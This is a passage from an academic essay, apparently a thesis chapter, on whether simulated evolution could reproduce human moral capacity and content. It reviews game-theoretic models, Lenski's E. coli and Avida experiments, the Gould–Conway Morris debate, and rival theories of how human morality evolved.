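Game theory shows that cooperation can fail in a world with mutation, inheritance and selection, so Gudmunsen's claim that it proves cooperation "adaptive in all worlds that share evolutionary forces" is false as stated. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with random pairing, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, and a defector earns one point more than a cooperator does against either kind. Selection therefore removes cooperation from any starting mix.

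In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) similarly claims that AIs meeting the conditions for evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things, but he offers a more definite mechanism. Extra food does little for a forager who has plenty but may save the life of one who has none, so two foragers can both gain by sharing their windfalls. Sharing could then benefit both even where the recipient gets no more than the giver gives up, which was the obstacle in Spronck and Berendsen's society. This works only if the foragers' luck varies, they meet again, and the one who was saved returns the favour. Vallstrom writes that cooperativeness is often adaptive, which is a safer claim than Gudmunsen's.

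Gudmunsen's conclusion can hold without the proof, because cooperation would have many chances to evolve in the rich world he wants. If a hundred lineages each had an independent 5% chance of becoming cooperative, at least one would do so more than 99% of the time. Those numbers are invented, but the variety of cooperative species on Earth suggests that the real chance per lineage is not tiny. For cooperative behaviour, then, the dependence premise is true of any single population but poses little problem for the designer. The designer can set and change the conditions that matter, and can simply start another run if a population ends in defection.

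### Dividing the proceeds

Successful cooperation produces something to share, and rules about fair shares are a good test case for moral content. Game theorists study how people divide things with a bargaining game devised by the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand part of a cake without consulting the other. If the demands fit within the cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. In Skyrms's simplest version, players can demand only a third, a half or two thirds. They meet at random and reproduce in proportion to the cake they receive, and their offspring make the same demand.

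The population can settle into either of two stable states. In one, everyone demands half the cake. A greedy mutant who demands two thirds then gets nothing, and a modest one who demands a third gets only that, while the others get half. In the other state, half the population is greedy and half is modest. Greedy agents get two thirds of a cake half the time and modest agents get a third every time, so both average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest agents and averages a quarter. Fair agents therefore can't spread, even though a third of all the cake is wasted.

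In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms reported that about 62% of randomly chosen starting populations reached equal division when the cake was cut into ten slices. The rest ended in a mixture of greedy and modest strategies. The figure depends on treating every starting mix as equally likely, which is convenient for the calculation, but there is no reason to think that ancestral humans started from a random mix.

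He again used correlation as the remedy. In the book's model, an agent whose strategy makes up a share *p* of the population meets its own kind with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *e* sets the strength of the correlation. If 30% of agents demand half and *e* is 0.2, they meet one another 44% of the time. This favours fair agents, who do better among their own kind than greedy or modest agents do among theirs. With *e* at 0.2, the greedy-modest mixture almost disappears, and nearly every population that begins with all three types ends in equal division.

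In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) objected that Skyrms's assumptions give every type the same tendency to meet its own kind, when only fair agents have a reason to seek each other out. Modest agents get the third they ask for from anyone, while greedy agents get nothing from each other and so have a reason to avoid their own kind. They built a model with a finite population, confirmed that it reproduced Skyrms's results under his assumptions, and then changed which types tended to meet.

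When only the fair agents sought each other out, at the same strength of 0.2, the trap came back. When greedy agents could also avoid each other equally well, the basin leading to the trap grew by roughly 67%. It grew by roughly another 13% when being choosy lowered agents' payoffs, since looking for the right partner takes time. Together, these two changes nearly doubled the basin. The figures are rough estimates, and the strengths and payoff reductions are arbitrary, so they are weak evidence of how often real societies would become unfair. But they undermine Skyrms's suggestion that the details of the process hardly matter.

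D'Arms and colleagues also question how often life resembles this game, which needs something like a referee to confiscate the cake. They accept that food might spoil while people argue over it, or that a fight might do more harm than the food is worth. But people in such situations usually know one another, which is another reason to doubt that they pair up at random.

Alexander (2000), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, replied with a model in which agents bargain on a spatial layout. According to Skyrms, islands of equal sharing form spontaneously in models of this type, and equal sharing quickly takes over if agents imitate their most prosperous neighbours. This is a good answer to the charge that equal division needs an arbitrary correlation, since geography supplies the correlation. The result still depends on conditions, however, because it requires people to bargain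 with their neighbours and copy them. To predict how an ancestral population would have divided its food, one would need to know who dealt with whom and how freely they could go elsewhere.

The most troubling variant for anyone who hopes to reproduce human morality comes from Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, as described by Skyrms. They gave each agent one of two visible but meaningless tags. Agents in their model respond to what they expect others to do, instead of inheriting a strategy. In one possible outcome, agents with the same tag split the cake equally, but when agents with different tags meet, one group always takes two thirds and the other always accepts a third. The population is then egalitarian within each group and has a class system between them, and only the history of play determines which group gets the larger share.

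All these agents behave fairly or unfairly without having a concept of fairness. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* notes that modellers usually define one strategy as moral in advance, then look for conditions under which the population converges on it. *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000) argues that an explanation of human morality must start from some view of what morality is. On the view it finds plausible, morality is tied to sanctions, which limits the evolutionary accounts that can help explain it.

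### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two theorists of cultural evolution, modelled sanctions in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their model, members of a group interact repeatedly. In each round they first choose whether to cooperate, which requires a sacrifice, and then whether to punish others, which harms the punisher but harms the target more. Boyd and Richerson call the important strategy moralistic. Members who follow it cooperate, punish those who don't, and also punish those who fail to punish.

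In an invented example, ten people share a norm of wearing a painful neck ring, which loses each of them 2 points a season. Anyone can fine an offender 1 point by giving up 0.5. If everybody enforces the norm, a person who takes the ring off saves 2 points but loses 9 in fines. A person who wears the ring but won't fine others saves 0.5 points whenever somebody slips, but loses 9 because the others fine that refusal too. Everyone does best by wearing the ring and enforcing the norm. This result doesn't depend on whether the ring benefits the group, so the same fines would uphold food sharing or the persecution of left-handed people equally well.

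The result depends on several conditions. Offenders have to lose more from punishment than they would from obeying. People who decline to punish have to be punished too, because otherwise they avoid the losses of enforcement and gradually replace the enforcers. Offences have to be rare enough that enforcers lose little by punishing them. Enforcers also have to be common already. One person who tried to impose the ring on nine others would lose 4.5 in a season by fining them all, plus 2 for wearing it. The model therefore explains how a norm persists but not how it became common.

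Boyd and Richerson found another route that does favour useful norms. If a person gains more from the group's cooperation than they would lose by coercing everyone else single-handedly, punishers can persist alongside people who cooperate only when punished, even if nobody punishes non-punishers. However, the loss from coercing everyone else increases as groups grow.

Almost any norm can persist, but norms may not all be equally likely. A norm that benefits everybody may be easier to establish, and groups with ruinous norms may not last. These pressures probably narrow the range of moral content without reducing it to one code, so the dependence premise is still well supported for this target. In the models, populations under the same rules can end up with different duties in several ways, none of which requires unusual circumstances.

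### Evolution run more than once

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and kept them in identical conditions, each in a flask with a little glucose. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. The laboratory also regularly freezes samples, so it can restart a population from an earlier point in its history. Because the ancestor and the conditions are the same, nearly all the differences between the twelve populations must be due to chance.

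The populations evolved similarly in many respects. All twelve grew faster than their ancestor in this environment, and their cells became larger. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate. The flasks had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, tested whether the ability to eat citrate required a single, extremely rare mutation that was equally unlikely in any ancestor, or depended on an earlier mutation. They restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at many points in the population's history. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations.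 Samples from later generations produced them significantly more often. Some change that had arisen by about generation 20,000 had made the ability much more likely to evolve, long before that change was of any use for eating citrate.

This is contingency, the dependence of an evolutionary outcome on chance events or on the order in which things happened. But its extent depended on the environment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew the species in media where citrate was the main food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Citrate use had looked like a once-in-30,000-generations accident, but it was close to routine when the environment rewarded it directly. A designer who knew what moral capacity was useful for might be able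 to select for it in the same way, but people disagree about what it was useful for.

The Avida platform allows a cleaner test, since the software can record each organism's full ancestry. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003) looked for the evolution of EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of binary digits and marks each position where they agree. Avida's organisms have only one built-in logical operation, and the shortest EQU program the researchers knew of used 19 instructions, so the function was unlikely to arise in one mutation.

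The researchers started 50 populations from the same organism, which could only copy itself. They rewarded the function EQU and eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations, by a different route in each. Some steps along the way lowered fitness when they first occurred. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it did not evolve in any of another 50 populations. The populations needed useful intermediate stages to evolve EQU, but no particular stage was essential.

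With the same starting point and rules, chance alone determined whether a complex ability, EQU, appeared within the time allowed. The probability was a little under one half, so a designer with enough computing time for five independent runs would get EQU at least once about 95% of the time. Changing the rewards was a much greater obstacle to evolving EQU than bad luck. If moral capacity resembles EQU, the most important historical conditions are those that made partial versions of it beneficial.

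The comparison is limited because moral capacity, unlike EQU, has no exact definition and a program cannot recognise it automatically. Nobody can say how many intermediate stages it needs.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the question of grain

Biologists have debated the same issue about the history of life as a whole. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if evolution could be rerun from the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit of strange marine animals about half a billion years old. He thought that luck had played a large part in which of those lineages survived, and that no observer at the time could have predicted which ones would. He concluded that a second run would probably produce nothing like humans.

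Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to describe those fossils, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected a great many cases of convergence, such as the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. He took them to show that only a few designs work well and that evolution repeatedly produces them. He thought life might be very rare, but that once it began, something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

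This disagreement is partly about how finely to describe the outcome. Lenski's populations all evolved faster growth, which fits Conway Morris's view, but only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which fits Gould's. The EQU experiment also fits both views, since many populations evolved the same function but no two did so by the same route.

A list of convergent traits is also biased, because it leaves out traits that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk. However long the list is, it can't show that a given trait was bound to evolve. And separate lineages often inherit some of the same genes. Vertebrates and octopuses use related genes to build their eyes, so their eyes did not evolve entirely independently. A simulation that starts from scratch would lack such shared genes.

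The evidence for convergence is strong for cooperation but weaker for feelings and social understanding, because the best candidates are mostly mammals and may have inherited these traits from a common ancestor. For moral capacity, humans are the only example that everyone accepts. Conway Morris can argue that intelligence converges and that moral capacity comes with it, but the animals usually cited for convergent intelligence, such as crows and octopuses, don't clearly have morality, so they may show only that intelligence evolves more easily than morality.

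### What a single origin can tell us

Blind evolution produced full morality once, but this doesn't show that morality is easy to produce. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the parallel argument about intelligence. They pointed out that it ignores an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain places contain anyone to do the observing. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however improbable it was.

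Suppose moral capacity arises either on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a billion. An astronomer who picked such a planet at random and found morality on it would have overwhelming evidence for the higher figure. But we didn't pick Earth at random. If the universe is large enough, creatures who wonder about the origin of their morality exist under both hypotheses, and all of them live on planets where morality evolved. We should therefore expect to find morality on our own planet under either hypothesis.

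How serious the selection effect is depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. One school says you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Another adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, which favours the view that evolving them is easy. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that such considerations can answer the objection wholly or partly, depending on how the dispute is resolved.

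They also looked for evidence less distorted by the selection effect. Abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent are useful because people would exist to study octopuses whether or not octopuses were clever. Similarly, we would learn much more about how easily moral capacity evolves from signs of norm-guided judgement in a distantly related species than from any further fact about moral evolution in humans, but nobody has clearly found such signs.

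Observers have to be intelligent, which is the trait Shulman and Bostrom discuss, but they may not have to be moral. If amoral species can also do science and ask about their origins, then the fact that the one scientific species we know of is moral is weak evidence that morality is common among intelligent species. Someone who initially considered every possible fraction of moral species equally likely would raise their average estimate from one half to two thirds after seeing one moral species. But if science depends on trust, honest reporting and shared rules, then only moral species can investigate the question, and we can learn nothing about the fraction from our own case.

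Whether the evolution of moral capacity depended on particular starting conditions or chance remains an open question. Biologists could decide between the two explanations of citrate use because they had frozen the ancestors and could rerun their evolution. Nobody can rerun human evolution this way, because the ancestral primates and the world they lived in are gone. A designer who wants to rely on simulated evolution needs some reason to think that moral capacity would emerge from a wide range of conditions, and the record of one species doesn't provide it. A critic who predicts that the attempt would fail needs to prove that the conditions were special, but a critic who says only that relying on it is unjustified doesn't need that proof.

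## Competing accounts of how human morality evolved

Most researchers who study the origins of human morality agree that our ancestors came to need one another more than other apes do. They disagree about which kind of need mattered and how it turned into morality. Some point to hunting in pairs, and others to war, competition between cultures, or majorities that united against bullies. Anyone trying to repeat the process would have to simulate different conditions for each account, and those conditions would not all produce the same morality.

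### Partners in the hunt

In *Precís of a natural history of human morality* (2018), the psychologist Michael Tomasello divides the evolution of human morality into two steps. In his account, the genus *Homo* appeared about 2 million years ago, and soon afterwards the climate became cooler and drier. Ground-living monkeys such as baboons spread and took much of the food early humans relied on. Some humans turned to scavenging. By about 400,000 years ago a later species, probably *Homo heidelbergensis*, was getting most of its food by hunting and gathering together, and anyone nobody wanted as a partner went hungry. This kind of selection, called partner choice, arises when individuals can choose whom to cooperate with and leave those who treat them badly. It favoured people who could coordinate with a partner and didn't hog the meat.

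People who need each other in this way have a reason to keep each other alive. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) compare this logic to kin selection in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. In the simplest case, helping a partner leaves the helper better off when *sb* > *c*, where *b* is the partner's gain, *c* is the helper's loss, and *s* is the fraction of the partner's gain that eventually comes back to the helper. If a forager can give a partner a gain of 3 at a loss of 1, the forager should help when more than a third of that gain will come back.

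That could explain sympathy, but Tomasello thinks fairness needed something more. Suppose two people hunt antelope, one chasing and the other spearing. Both know how each role should be done, and either could take either one, so the same standards apply to whoever fills the role. Because the hunt also fails without both of them, they come to see each other as equally deserving of the meat. Before setting out, they commit to playing their parts and sharing the kill. A partner who breaks the commitment deserves blame, and feels guilty if they agree that they deserve it.

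The second step came with modern humans. Groups grew, split into bands that still belonged to one tribe, and competed with other tribes. People had to cooperate with tribe members they had never met, whom they recognised by how they talked or prepared food. They also had to conform to the tribe's customs to survive, and the customs that concerned sympathy and fairness became moral norms, which people treated as objectively right. Tomasello's précis dates this step to about 150,000 years ago. *The Origins of Morality* (Tomasello, 2018), a magazine version of the same account, gives more than 200,000 years in the main text and 150,000 in a box.

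The account predicts a morality of fairness between partners and loyalty to one's own culture that does not extend fully to outsiders. According to Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, people regarded members of other groups as competitors or free riders with no claim on what the group produced.

The anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes point instead to child care. Human mothers, unlike other ape mothers, left their infants with helpers part of the time, so infants who could read an adult's mood and attract attention did better. This explains why babies share attention and emotion with adults years before they can hunt, which Tomasello's original account did not. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera accept the point and combine the two accounts. They propose that abilities that first helped infants extended into adulthood, while adult abilities came to appear earlier in childhood. *Social interdependencies*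 traces moral obligation to parental care in many species, with humans differing mainly in how widely they extend it. On that view, moral obligation began long before 400,000 years ago.

In *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality*, the philosopher Philip Pettit finds Tomasello's story about collaboration plausible but doubts that it also explains why people began to think in moral terms. A programmer can simulate this collaboration by making food that takes two agents to catch and letting the agents choose their partners. The robots that pushed large tokens together already did something similar, but they had no notion of what a partner deserved. To reproduce Tomasello's first step, the programmer would also need agents that can form a joint goal, imagine swapping roles and apply one standard to both. Those abilities would either have to evolve, which nobody has shown in a simulation,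 or come from the programmer.

### A market for partners

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber use partner choice to explain why people regard a particular share as fair. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), they suppose that our ancestors had many ways to profit from working together and could usually find someone else to work with. They don't give a firm date for these conditions.

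Suppose a skilled hunter adds 8 units of meat to any team's catch and an unskilled hunter adds 4, so a mixed pair catches 12. If the unskilled hunter insists on half, the skilled one gets 6 but could get 8 with an equally skilled partner. If the skilled hunter insists on 10, the unskilled one gets 2 but could get 4 with another unskilled partner. Only a division of 8 and 4 keeps both in the partnership, and it matches what each contributed.

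Baumard and colleagues argue that, over many generations, people who offered too little when dividing what they produced together lost their partners, while those who offered too much went short. Selection then favoured a real concern for fairness over case-by-case calculation, they argue, because people who calculate sometimes misjudge when they can get away with cheating, and one mistake can ruin a reputation. Under the resulting morality, people are entitled to shares in proportion to their contributions, even if those shares are unequal.

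Pereira, in *Machine Ethics*, contrasts the mutualist view with accounts based on punishment or culture. On the mutualist view, morality became useful because people came to need partners more; it did not first become stable through punishment and then make cooperation possible. If that order is right, a simulator could leave out punishment and concentrate on the market for partners.

But this mechanism works only if people can switch partners easily. If finding a new partner takes effort worth 3 units of meat, the skilled hunter will accept as little as 5 and the unskilled hunter as little as 1. Any division between those limits can survive, and whoever bargains harder gets more. The mechanism also fails if someone can take the meat by force. A simulation would therefore have to make strong assumptions about the human past: that people differed in ability, had many alternative partners,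 could find them easily, knew something about how others divided things, and were protected from force.

### Altruism and war

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles start from conflict between groups. They suppose that groups of foragers often fought during the Late Pleistocene (about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago) and the early Holocene, the period that followed.

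Each agent in their simulation inherits two traits, being either altruistic or not and either tolerant or parochial. Altruists give up something to benefit their whole group. Tolerant agents profit from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial agents miss those profits because they are hostile to outsiders. Only agents that are both parochial and altruistic fight for their group. In a war, the group with more fighters tends to win, and its descendants replace the losers.

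Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Altruists make sacrifices that their non-altruistic neighbours avoid, and parochial agents lose the gains from trade. The two traits can spread together because parochialism makes wars more likely and altruism provides people willing to fight them. The simulated populations tended to settle into one of two states, another case of separate basins of attraction. In one, most agents were parochial altruists and wars were common. In the other, most agents were tolerant of outsiders but selfish within their own group, and groups traded in peace.

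In *On the Evolutionary Origins of Equity* (2017), Debove, Baumard and André simulated evolution under partner choice. Agents produced a resource in pairs and could reject a partner over how that partner wanted to divide it. The agents evolved to divide the resource in proportion to each partner's contribution, and a version with neural networks gave the same result.

If the behaviour that evolved in each simulation were extended to new cases, partner-choice agents would work with a skilled stranger and give the stranger a full share, because only the contribution matters to them. Parochial altruists would refuse to deal with the stranger and might attack. If a member of the group could no longer work, partner-choice agents would give that person nothing, because they share in proportion to contribution. Parochial altruists would go on helping, because their gifts benefit everyone in the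 group. Neither population would have any reason to help a stranger who cannot work, though in many human moralities people are expected to help in that case.

The programmers' design choices did much to determine these results. Debove and colleagues gave their agents no groups to belong to, so the agents could not discriminate against outsiders even if doing so would have benefited them. Choi and Bowles defined hostility to outsiders as an inheritable trait and made it necessary for fighting. Their simulation shows that parochialism can evolve alongside altruism, but the agents could not evolve a third option, such as defending the group while trading with peaceful neighbours. A designer who doesn't know which account is true would have to decide before the first run whether the agents should live in groups, and this decision largely determines whose interests count in the resulting morality.

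### Competition between cultures

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich also give competition between groups a central role, but in their account the groups differ in their norms. This avoids an old problem with genetic selection between groups: migration erases the differences. If 90% of one group and 10% of another carry a gene for helping, and a fifth of each group then moves to the other, the figures become 74% and 26%. A few more exchanges make the groups nearly identical. Differences in norms can survive migration because newcomers can adopt the local rules. A group that insists on sharing meat can absorb the same number of migrants and still have everyone sharing.

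In this account, people learn most of what they know by copying others, especially the successful and the majority. Copying and punishment can stabilise many different norms, useful or harmful, so neighbouring groups end up with different rules. Groups with more useful rules survive longer, attract more immigrants and have more imitators among their neighbours. In a model by Boyd and Richerson (2002), a useful norm spreads from group to group simply because people tend to copy those who are doing better. Over many generations, living under such norms also changes human genes, because people who quickly pick up a rule, care about following it and object when others break it do better than people who have to learn each rule through punishment. Henrich and his colleagues call the result a norm psychology.

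These theorists generally date the process to the last few hundred thousand years and think that tribes marked by shared customs existed by the Late Pleistocene. They expect moralities to favour cooperation within the group, to vary a good deal between societies and to include some rules that benefit nobody. They also expect outsiders to get less protection, though a stranger who adopts the local customs may eventually count as an insider.

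A simulation would need many groups, agents that both inherit genes and learn from each other, and enough migration and competition for norms to spread. This is feasible with simple agents. But many sets of norms could sustain a group equally well, so a second run might produce the same norm psychology with different moral content.

### Coalitions against bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that people decided what the rules should be, which no one does in the accounts so far. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that the members of egalitarian societies deliberately shaped those societies. His later books developed this into a theory of how morality began. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, Cofnas (2020) sets out the theory as follows.

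1. Our ape ancestors enjoyed dominating others, were able to submit and disliked being dominated. Strong males took what they wanted.
2. By about 250,000 years ago humans were regularly hunting large animals. Hunters who went hungry while a bully kept the meat would hunt badly, so everyone else had a strong reason to stop him.
3. The weaker members joined forces and dominated the would-be leaders. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.
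4. Language let them agree on what kind of group they wanted and pass on news of offences. They used the same collective power against thieves and cheats, starting with gossip and ridicule and going as far as expulsion or killing.
5. People who took the rules to heart avoided trouble better than people who obeyed only when someone was watching. This selection produced a conscience, with feelings such as shame.

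Boehm calls the last step social selection because who does well depends on other people's preferences. His later article *The moral consequences of social selection* treats group punishment as an addition to partner choice. A bully is an unattractive partner, and his whole band may also kill him.

The theory predicts a morality that condemns bullying, theft and stinginess and requires people to share large game more or less equally. The equality holds mainly among adult men. The theory also predicts a conscience with a calculating side. Pereira reports Boehm's view that people with strong selfish tendencies could leave as many descendants as anyone else if they controlled themselves well, and that the genes behind those tendencies therefore survived. A designer who reproduced this process might therefore get agents that behave well because they restrain a desire to dominate. These agents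 could be dangerous where no coalition could punish them.

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten dispute the third step. They think foragers simply refuse to take orders, so no hierarchy forms that would need reversing. Refusing orders, unlike reversing a hierarchy, gives nobody the power to impose rules on others. Cofnas sides with Boehm, arguing that known foragers actively punish people who try to dominate and go on to enforce rules about many other things.

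A simulation of this account would need agents that differ in strength, food too valuable to leave to a bully, and some way for the weak to beat the strong, such as weapons or greater numbers. The agents would also need to gossip and to agree on a plan, which is much more demanding than anything in the simulations of Choi and Bowles or of Debove and colleagues.

### Whether majorities designed the norms

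Cofnas uses Boehm's account to attack the standard models of cultural evolution, including those of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich. In these models, individuals choose whom to copy, and a norm spreads through their learning habits, through natural selection or by chance. Cofnas argues that individual learning habits hardly matter where a ruler or a group can force a norm on everybody. Cofnas's example is the 1492 order that made the Jews of Spain convert, leave or die. The order caused the conversions, so the converts' learning habits can't explain them.

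Cofnas argues that majority coalitions in foraging bands had the power to impose rules from at least 250,000 years ago. In his account, they used it on matters that affected the group, such as sharing and violence, but let people make spears as they liked. A hunter caught keeping meat for himself couldn't defend himself by saying that he had copied the rules of a more successful band nearby. Cofnas concludes that the standard models of cultural evolution may work for tools and techniques but are wrong about how moral norms spread.

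The two sides also disagree about the order of events. In Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Bowles's 2010 model of coordinated punishment, some individuals inherit a tendency to punish cheats when enough others signal that they will join in. Groups that happen to contain enough of these individuals prosper, and the tendency spreads. Boehm and Cofnas argue that people without this tendency agreed to punish offenders, and that selection favoured people suited to living under punishment only after that. A simulation of the first sequence can use very simple agents, but a simulation of the second has to start with agents that can foresee the effects of a rule and discuss it.

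Cofnas is right that copying a hairstyle and obeying a rule under threat are different processes, but his conclusion is too sweeping. He allows that a whole band can decide to adopt the rules of a more successful neighbour. If bands did this, useful norms would still have spread by competition and imitation between groups, and the models would only need to treat the band as the one that copies. Cultural evolutionists have also given reasons to doubt that foresight played a large part. Chudek, Henrich and a colleague argue that people predict the effects of institutions badly, that powerful factions serve themselves, and that many societies have kept harmful institutions. Majority rule is a fairly good answer to the point about factions, but it doesn't make anyone better at prediction.

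Cofnas acknowledges that laboratory experiments on how people follow norms will not settle this dispute, because both theories predict much the same psychology. The dispute still matters a lot to designers of artificial systems. If majorities chose the norms, moral content depended on what those majorities wanted and understood, and blind selection would be a poor substitute for their choices. Cofnas also considers whether early rule-makers discovered moral truths by reasoning and enforced them, which would make moral content easier to recover, but he thinks this probably did not happen.

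### Rules as repairs

Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) also describes small groups making rules together, but begins with a different problem. Our ancestors cared about some of their companions some of the time, which was enough to let them live together, but not smoothly. Someone would help an ally one day and abandon him the next, and the group would spend hours calming everyone down. Kitcher calls such lapses altruism failures.

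The remedy was normative guidance, the self-restraint that Kitcher's hesitating chimpanzee only hints at. People may at first have obeyed rules only because they feared punishment. Later they discussed the rules calmly, on roughly equal terms, and gradually came to respect them as their own. Bands tried different codes, and the more successful ones spread. Kitcher thinks this was under way at least 50,000 years ago.

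On one account, the earliest rules probably dealt with sharing scarce goods and avoiding violence inside the band. Later rules depended on which problems a group met and what it tried. People eventually extended rules that had worked among themselves to protect outsiders. No code is final, because each solution can create new problems, but a code can improve on its predecessor by repairing failures better.

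To follow Kitcher's account, a simulation would have to start with agents that are already partly altruistic, suffer when cooperation breaks down, and can state a rule and restrain themselves. Gudmunsen's "artificial chimp" would be close to the right starting point, but it would also need language. Most of what Kitcher describes would then happen through discussion and teaching, so a simulation that changed only the agents' genes would leave it out.

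### Whether moral judgement is an adaptation

Kitcher's account raises a question about all the others: did natural selection produce moral judgement because it was useful, or did people invent it using abilities that had evolved for other reasons? Reading is an example of the second possibility. It depends on evolved eyesight and language, but nobody thinks selection shaped a capacity for reading, since writing is only a few thousand years old.

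Richard Joyce defends the first answer in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He argues that being a reliable cooperator has benefits, but that prudence alone would not be enough to secure them because it is weak when temptation is near. Suppose that stealing food is worth 5 now, and that the reputation for honesty lost by stealing is worth 8 next month. A person who values next month's benefits at half their size compares 4 with 5 and steals. Someone who believes that stealing is forbidden, whatever one happens to want, doesn't make the comparison. In Joyce's view, this sense of inescapable authority distinguishes moral judgement from liking and disliking, and it helped people who had it to control themselves and to convince others that they could be trusted. He adds that moral judgement appears in every known society and early in childhood, and he doubts that punishment alone could teach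 a child the difference between an action that is wrong and one that merely gets you into trouble.

*Evolution of Morality* (2010), by Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, distinguishes three claims. Hardly anyone denies the first, that some parts of moral psychology, such as certain emotions, evolved. The second is that normative cognition evolved, meaning the general ability to learn norms, judge by them and feel moved to follow and enforce them. Machery and Mallon find this plausible. The third is that moral judgement evolved as a distinct kind of normative judgement. They find the evidence for this weak, and suggest that some societies may not separate moral norms from other norms as modern Western philosophers do.

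Jesse Prinz goes further in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) and *Is Morality Innate?* (2008), arguing that people build morality from emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt, together with memory, imitation and an understanding of other minds, none of which evolved for morality. When a child misbehaves, parents punish the child, withdraw affection or point out someone's distress, and the child comes to feel bad about the action itself. Every society's need for certain values, such as limits on violence within the group, can explain why nearly all societies share them, though other rules vary enormously.

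Joyce shows how moral judgement could have been useful, but a useful ability can also be a by-product or an invention. Cooking, for example, is useful and universal, but people invented it. Prinz has to show that general learning and emotion are enough to give children the idea of a rule that holds regardless of what anyone wants, and his account of punishment and affection explains moral feelings better than it explains that idea. Machery and Mallon's middle position seems the easiest to defend. It narrows the disagreement to whether anything specifically moral needed its own history of selection, because normative cognition already covers most of what moral capacity requires.

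The answer also depends on what counts as moral. *Questioning origins* argues that theories that base morality on emotions must decide which emotions are moral, and that this decision involves ethical assumptions. A researcher who counts only guilt as a moral emotion will look for a different origin from one who also counts contempt.

The incest taboo shows why an evolved disposition is not by itself a moral rule. On a widely accepted theory, people evolved to feel sexual aversion towards anyone they grew up with, and the taboo expresses that aversion. Cofnas revives two objections to this theory. Bernard Williams pointed out that the taboo is about siblings, not childhood companions in general. Arthur Wolf pointed out that the taboo forbids the act to everyone, while the aversion affects only one's own behaviour. Selection in a simulation could easily produce agents that avoid mating with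 their nest-mates. But those agents would not object when other agents mated with theirs, and nothing in the selection process would push them towards objecting.

If Prinz is right, simulating genetic evolution alone might eventually produce agents with emotions, memory and a talent for imitation, but they would have no morality until they had lived together, argued and taught their young. A designer would also need to simulate cultural evolution, but could skip the genetic simulation by building suitable minds directly. The unknown historical conditions that shaped the content of human morality would include thousands of years of unrecorded conversations and quarrels.

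### How far the accounts fit together

Many of these accounts could be true together. Tomasello's first step relies on partner choice, as Baumard and colleagues' account does, and his second step resembles the cultural competition that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe. Cofnas suggests that partner choice could have shaped a sense of fairness before about 250,000 years ago, and that coalitions began enforcing rules after that. Even then, people could have shared big game under the band's rules and chosen their own partners for smaller ventures. War could have selected for altruistic genes and useful norms at the same time. The discussions Kitcher proposes could have taken place in the kind of band Boehm describes.

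The accounts still conflict over how people share. When a skilled and an unskilled hunter bring home 12 units of big game, Baumard's mechanism favours giving the skilled hunter 8 and the other 4, while Boehm's favours something near 6 each. People care about both contribution and equality, which may mean both mechanisms operated, but anyone simulating them would have to decide how strong to make each. The accounts also differ on whether punishment created morality or only supported it, and on how much anyone foresaw.

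If only one of the accounts is true, the designer has to guess which, but the task would be no easier if several were true. The simulation would then need several sets of conditions, in the right order and with the right relative strengths, and none of the accounts specifies those strengths. The accounts differ less about moral capacity than about moral content. Nearly all of them describe the evolution of creatures that learn norms and care about following them, but they differ over equality and the treatment of outsiders and people who cannot contribute. The table lists what each account would require.

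| Account | Condition and date | Process | Morality predicted | What a simulator would have to build in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasello | Obligatory joint foraging by about 400,000 years ago; larger, competing groups from about 150,000 to over 200,000 years ago | People choose good partners and see them as equals, then conform to group-wide norms | Fairness between partners, loyalty to the culture, outsiders excluded | Food that requires teamwork, joint goals, exchangeable roles, then competing groups |
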